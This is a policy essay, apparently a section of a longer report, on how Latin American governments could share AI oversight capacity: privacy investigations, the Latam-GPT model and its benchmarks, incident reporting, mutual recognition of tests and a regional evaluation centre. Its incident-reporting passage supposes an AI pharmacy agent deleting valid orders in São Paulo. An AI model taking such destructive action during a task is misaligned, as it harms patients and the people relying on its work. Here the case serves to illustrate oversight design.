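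A joint investigation can reach a result, as one in Canada did. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta also began investigating OpenAI in 2023. They concluded that it had collected personal information, including sensitive information about minors, without adequate consent, according to apd.cat's *Canada closes investigation into OpenAI*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published a report that also describes OpenAI's models and business.

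The Canadians had an easier task because they had to coordinate four authorities in one country, rather than sixteen under different national laws. A smaller group might therefore suit Latin America better. For example, Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay could agree on one questionnaire to send a company and a date for a common report, then each decide whether to impose a sanction.

The network also spreads model rules. Besides its 2017 standards, it has issued *Recomendaciones generales para el tratamiento de datos en IA*, general recommendations on processing data in AI. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos* (Remolina Angarita, 2026), a study for the intergovernmental Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), proposes an update to the standards. The proposal, which represents only Remolina Angarita's views, would add a right to an explanation of automated decisions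 and some bans modelled on Article 5 of the EU AI Act. If the network adopted it and legislators followed, parts of the AI Act could enter national law through data protection statutes, even in countries that never pass an AI bill.

That route is not available to countries with no statute to amend. Remolina Angarita found that Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela have no general data protection law. Enforcement varies widely among countries that have one. He reports that Peru's authority inspected 336 organisations in 2023 and imposed fines of more than 7.6 million soles, of which it collected about 2.8 million. About a year after Panama's law took effect, its authority had handled 43 complaints and issued eight fines. A few busier authorities would probably do most of the work in a joint investigation.

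### Declarations, assessments and a treaty

In October 2023, ministers and officials from about twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago and declared they would work towards an intergovernmental council on AI. The 2024 Montevideo declaration added a work plan. These meetings give officials contacts in other countries' ministries, which may help when they need to ask about a supplier. But the process doesn't appear to have produced a team that can test a system, and it isn't legally binding, so a new minister can drop it.

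Africa has gone further with a common text. The African Union's executive council, which represents 55 countries, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that could lay the foundation for a binding instrument. The strategy includes local risks that the EU's risk levels do not single out, such as pollution from electronic waste and the loss of African languages and knowledge. Latin American ministers could borrow that idea, since a shared list of regional risks would help small authorities choose what to inspect.

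In UNESCO's readiness assessments, a local team answers questions about a whole country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. Chile has completed an assessment, followed by other countries including Mexico. A government can learn from an assessment that, for instance, nobody in its health ministry understands AI procurement. The assessments do not cover individual AI systems, and governments face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

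The Council of Europe's convention is the only arrangement in the table that can create legal duties. States that ratify it must have an independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. The five Latin American states that helped negotiate the treaty did not take on this duty by doing so. Ratification would give an authority's defenders a legal argument in a budget dispute, but the treaty has no fines for a state that underfunds its regulator. Mexico abolished INAI despite a similar promise under an earlier Council of Europe treaty.

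### The network with no Latin American member

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the government bodies that know most about testing frontier models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No Latin American country is a member. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can join without a frontier developer or a large economy, and several Latin American economies are larger than Kenya's. A government in the region would probably need an institute, or at least a small technical team, to take part.

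The network began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guide to good practice, completed in 2026 for outside evaluators, covers how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs.

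A regulator in Quito can read the guide without being a member, and the institutes have published other advice that suits an authority with little money. France's institute recommends that evaluators on small budgets first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal. But non-members miss the discussions in which members compare difficulties and settle on methods, and they have no say in which languages and risks the members work on.

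Members of the network have interests of their own. NIST (2026) said in February that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US member, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### What Latam-GPT teaches

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the development of Latam-GPT, an AI model for Latin America and the Caribbean. CENIA presented it on 10 February 2026 with the Chilean government, the development bank CAF, Amazon's cloud company AWS and Data Observatory, according to Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026). According to a copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, more than 75 institutions gathered the data.

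The developers started with Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters whose weights Meta had published, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 20 countries. The text is in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and many of the sources are libraries, universities and congresses whose records may never have been used to train earlier models. The developers then used example answers to teach the model to follow instructions.

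Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, a set of slides by the person who led this training, estimates the computing it needed with a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23

That is about one-eightieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Florez estimates that Llama was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the same formula the Latin American team added only about 2% to the computing Meta had already done.

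Florez also estimates that the extra training would take 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips six days and cost $360,000. Six days seems too short, because the chips would have to run at about twice the speed they can reach in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even so, the project was cheap. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) puts its initial funding at about $550,000, of which CENIA allocated $300,000 and CAF promised the rest. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile separately invested $10 million in a supercomputing centre.

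CENIA released LatamGPT's weights on 1 June without benchmark scores or a technical report. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, the independent researcher vgaraujov compared the model with the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained to follow instructions and with two newer models.

| Test, in Spanish | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
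| Trueque (regional questions, reviewed by people) | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU-ProX (reasoning and academic knowledge) | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

Latam-GPT scored slightly higher than Llama on questions about the region but much lower on general questions. The researcher suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material makes a model lose old abilities, but could not prove it without an intermediate version of the model. Florez's slides support this suspicion. They show accuracy on a general-knowledge test falling from 73% to 63% during the team's work, and describe experiments with slower learning and with mixing science material back in.

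Regulators could learn from people who have trained a model. These people can check a developer's compute figure against a legal threshold with simple arithmetic. They know that further training can damage a model, so a bank that retrains an open-weight model cannot rely on the original developer's test results. They also know which records a team keeps during training, and so which records an authority can reasonably demand. Regulators could also learn from the missing report, since a publicly backed project with good reason to be open still released its model before the documents a supervisor would want.

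Building Latam-GPT teaches much less about the risks of frontier models, which are trained with far more computing power, trained extensively to act as agents, and tested by their developers for skills such as hacking. Latam-GPT's developers did not have to decide whether their model was too dangerous to release, or how to monitor thousands of agents at work. They also had access to the model's weights, whereas a regulator can usually examine a closed model only through a customer account.

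The model's tests may be more useful to regulators than the model itself. CHOCLO has 104,847 questions, which an authority can use to test any chatbot. Such questions matter because chatbots may know less about Latin America than about Spain. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 88.0% of Spanish-language questions about Spain and 81.5% of those about Latin America, although the Latin American questions may have been harder. Universities already share work of this kind. Researchers from Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay helped create *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of models in Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America. These tests mostly measure knowledge and language skills, so authorities would have to add their own questions about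 harm, such as dangerous medical advice.

The people who built Latam-GPT work mainly for CENIA and universities, so regulators would have to hire or borrow them, in competition with employers abroad. CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, reports that the gap between Latin America and the world average in AI talent has widened faster since 2022.

### Common incident reports

*An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, contains the most detailed recent list of proposals for sharing capacity in the region. Levy Yeyati suggests shared audit services, common test data, mutual recognition of AI evaluations, and training for regulators and judges. He also asks whether countries should agree on minimum standards for audits, transparency and incident reporting. The paper is partly a case for the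 bank's role as convener and funder, and it includes no budgets or deadlines for these ideas.

Levy Yeyati thinks that registers of AI systems, procurement clauses and basic incident reporting could come first, while certification and specialised evaluation units may need longer. He supports this order with a measure of digital government on which the region scored 9% for monitoring, against 44% for OECD countries.

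Shared incident reporting looks like the best place to start. If several countries used the same form, a health official in Lima could learn that an AI pharmacy agent had deleted valid orders in São Paulo. The authorities could exchange short summaries that give the product, model, version and type of failure but omit the names of patients and hospitals. They would not need a treaty, although each country would still need a domestic duty to report.

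Unequal budgets matter less for this proposal than for others. A country that records two incidents a year gains more from its neighbours' reports than it spends on sending its own, and Brazil would get early warnings from other countries. A new government could end an exchange that rested on a minister's promise, so authorities should write the form into their own regulations. The US government would also have less to object to than in most proposals, because hospitals and banks would do the reporting. Developers might still complain if a summary revealed trade secrets.

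### Recognising foreign test results

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests instead of repeating them. Recognition can also be one-way, as in Argentina's promise to accept US clearance of medical devices. Levy Yeyati asks whether recognition agreements with the home countries of multinational companies could reduce duplicate work while still meeting local aims.

Recognising foreign test results makes good sense for a frontier model's hacking ability, which does not change much from country to country. No authority in the region could test it as well as the UK institute does. But governments cannot recognise results they have not seen. Safety reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office, and the UK institute chooses what to publish. Before promising to recognise any results, a government would need an agreement to receive confidential ones and staff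 able to understand them.

Foreign test results are much less informative about faults that appear only in local use. Foreign institutes could therefore test for dangerous capabilities while Latin American universities test for local faults.

This proposal saves small authorities the most money, and a change of government would do it little harm because published results remain available. The difficulty is political, since a country that recognised only European results could annoy Washington, and one that recognised only American results would be relying on a government that opposes most regulation of AI. An authority could instead accept any report, whichever country it came from, that followed the measurement network's guide and disclosed who paid for the test and what access the testers had. The EU and the United States both belong to that network, so neither could easily object.

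### A regional evaluation centre

A regional centre would employ people to test AI systems for several countries and send the results to national authorities, which would keep the power to act on them. It would be well suited to host the shared audit services and test data that Levy Yeyati proposes, although he does not propose such a centre.

The cost would be modest. For example, ten testers at $60,000 a year each, plus $400,000 for computing and travel, would cost $1 million a year. If ten countries split this equally, each would pay $100,000, which would be negligible for Brazil but might be hard for a small authority to find. If they paid in proportion to GDP, Brazil and Mexico would provide most of the money and would probably expect to choose most of the systems tested. A compromise would be to scale the fees but guarantee each member a minimum number of tests.

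Changes of government are a greater danger. Rivero recalls the fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a union of South American states, announced in 2009 to reduce dependence on internet routes through the United States. The network never materialised, and UNASUR itself collapsed in 2019. Latam-GPT has so far survived a change of government. President Boric launched it a month before he left office, and CENIA released the weights under his successor. This may be because universities and research centres did much of the work, so the project did not need every new president's support. An evaluation centre would have a better chance of lasting if a university hosted it and members paid for several years in advance.

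The centre would also have to refuse some offers of help. In October 2026, Microsoft promised Latam-GPT $250,000 in cloud computing credits until February 2027, and its staff will help write the technical plan, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). That is reasonable for a project that builds a model, but a centre that tested Microsoft's products on Microsoft's computers would have a conflict of interest. European money would be easier to accept, although US companies might then accuse the centre of acting for the EU. Contributions from members, or from a development bank in which the region's governments have a large share, would attract fewer objections.

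A smaller group of countries could begin without waiting for the whole region. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay already have some practice working together. Levy Yeyati notes that they cooperated on rules for electronic commerce and data flows through the Mercosur trade bloc. They could start by jointly testing a chatbot used in all four countries, in Spanish, Portuguese and Guaraní.
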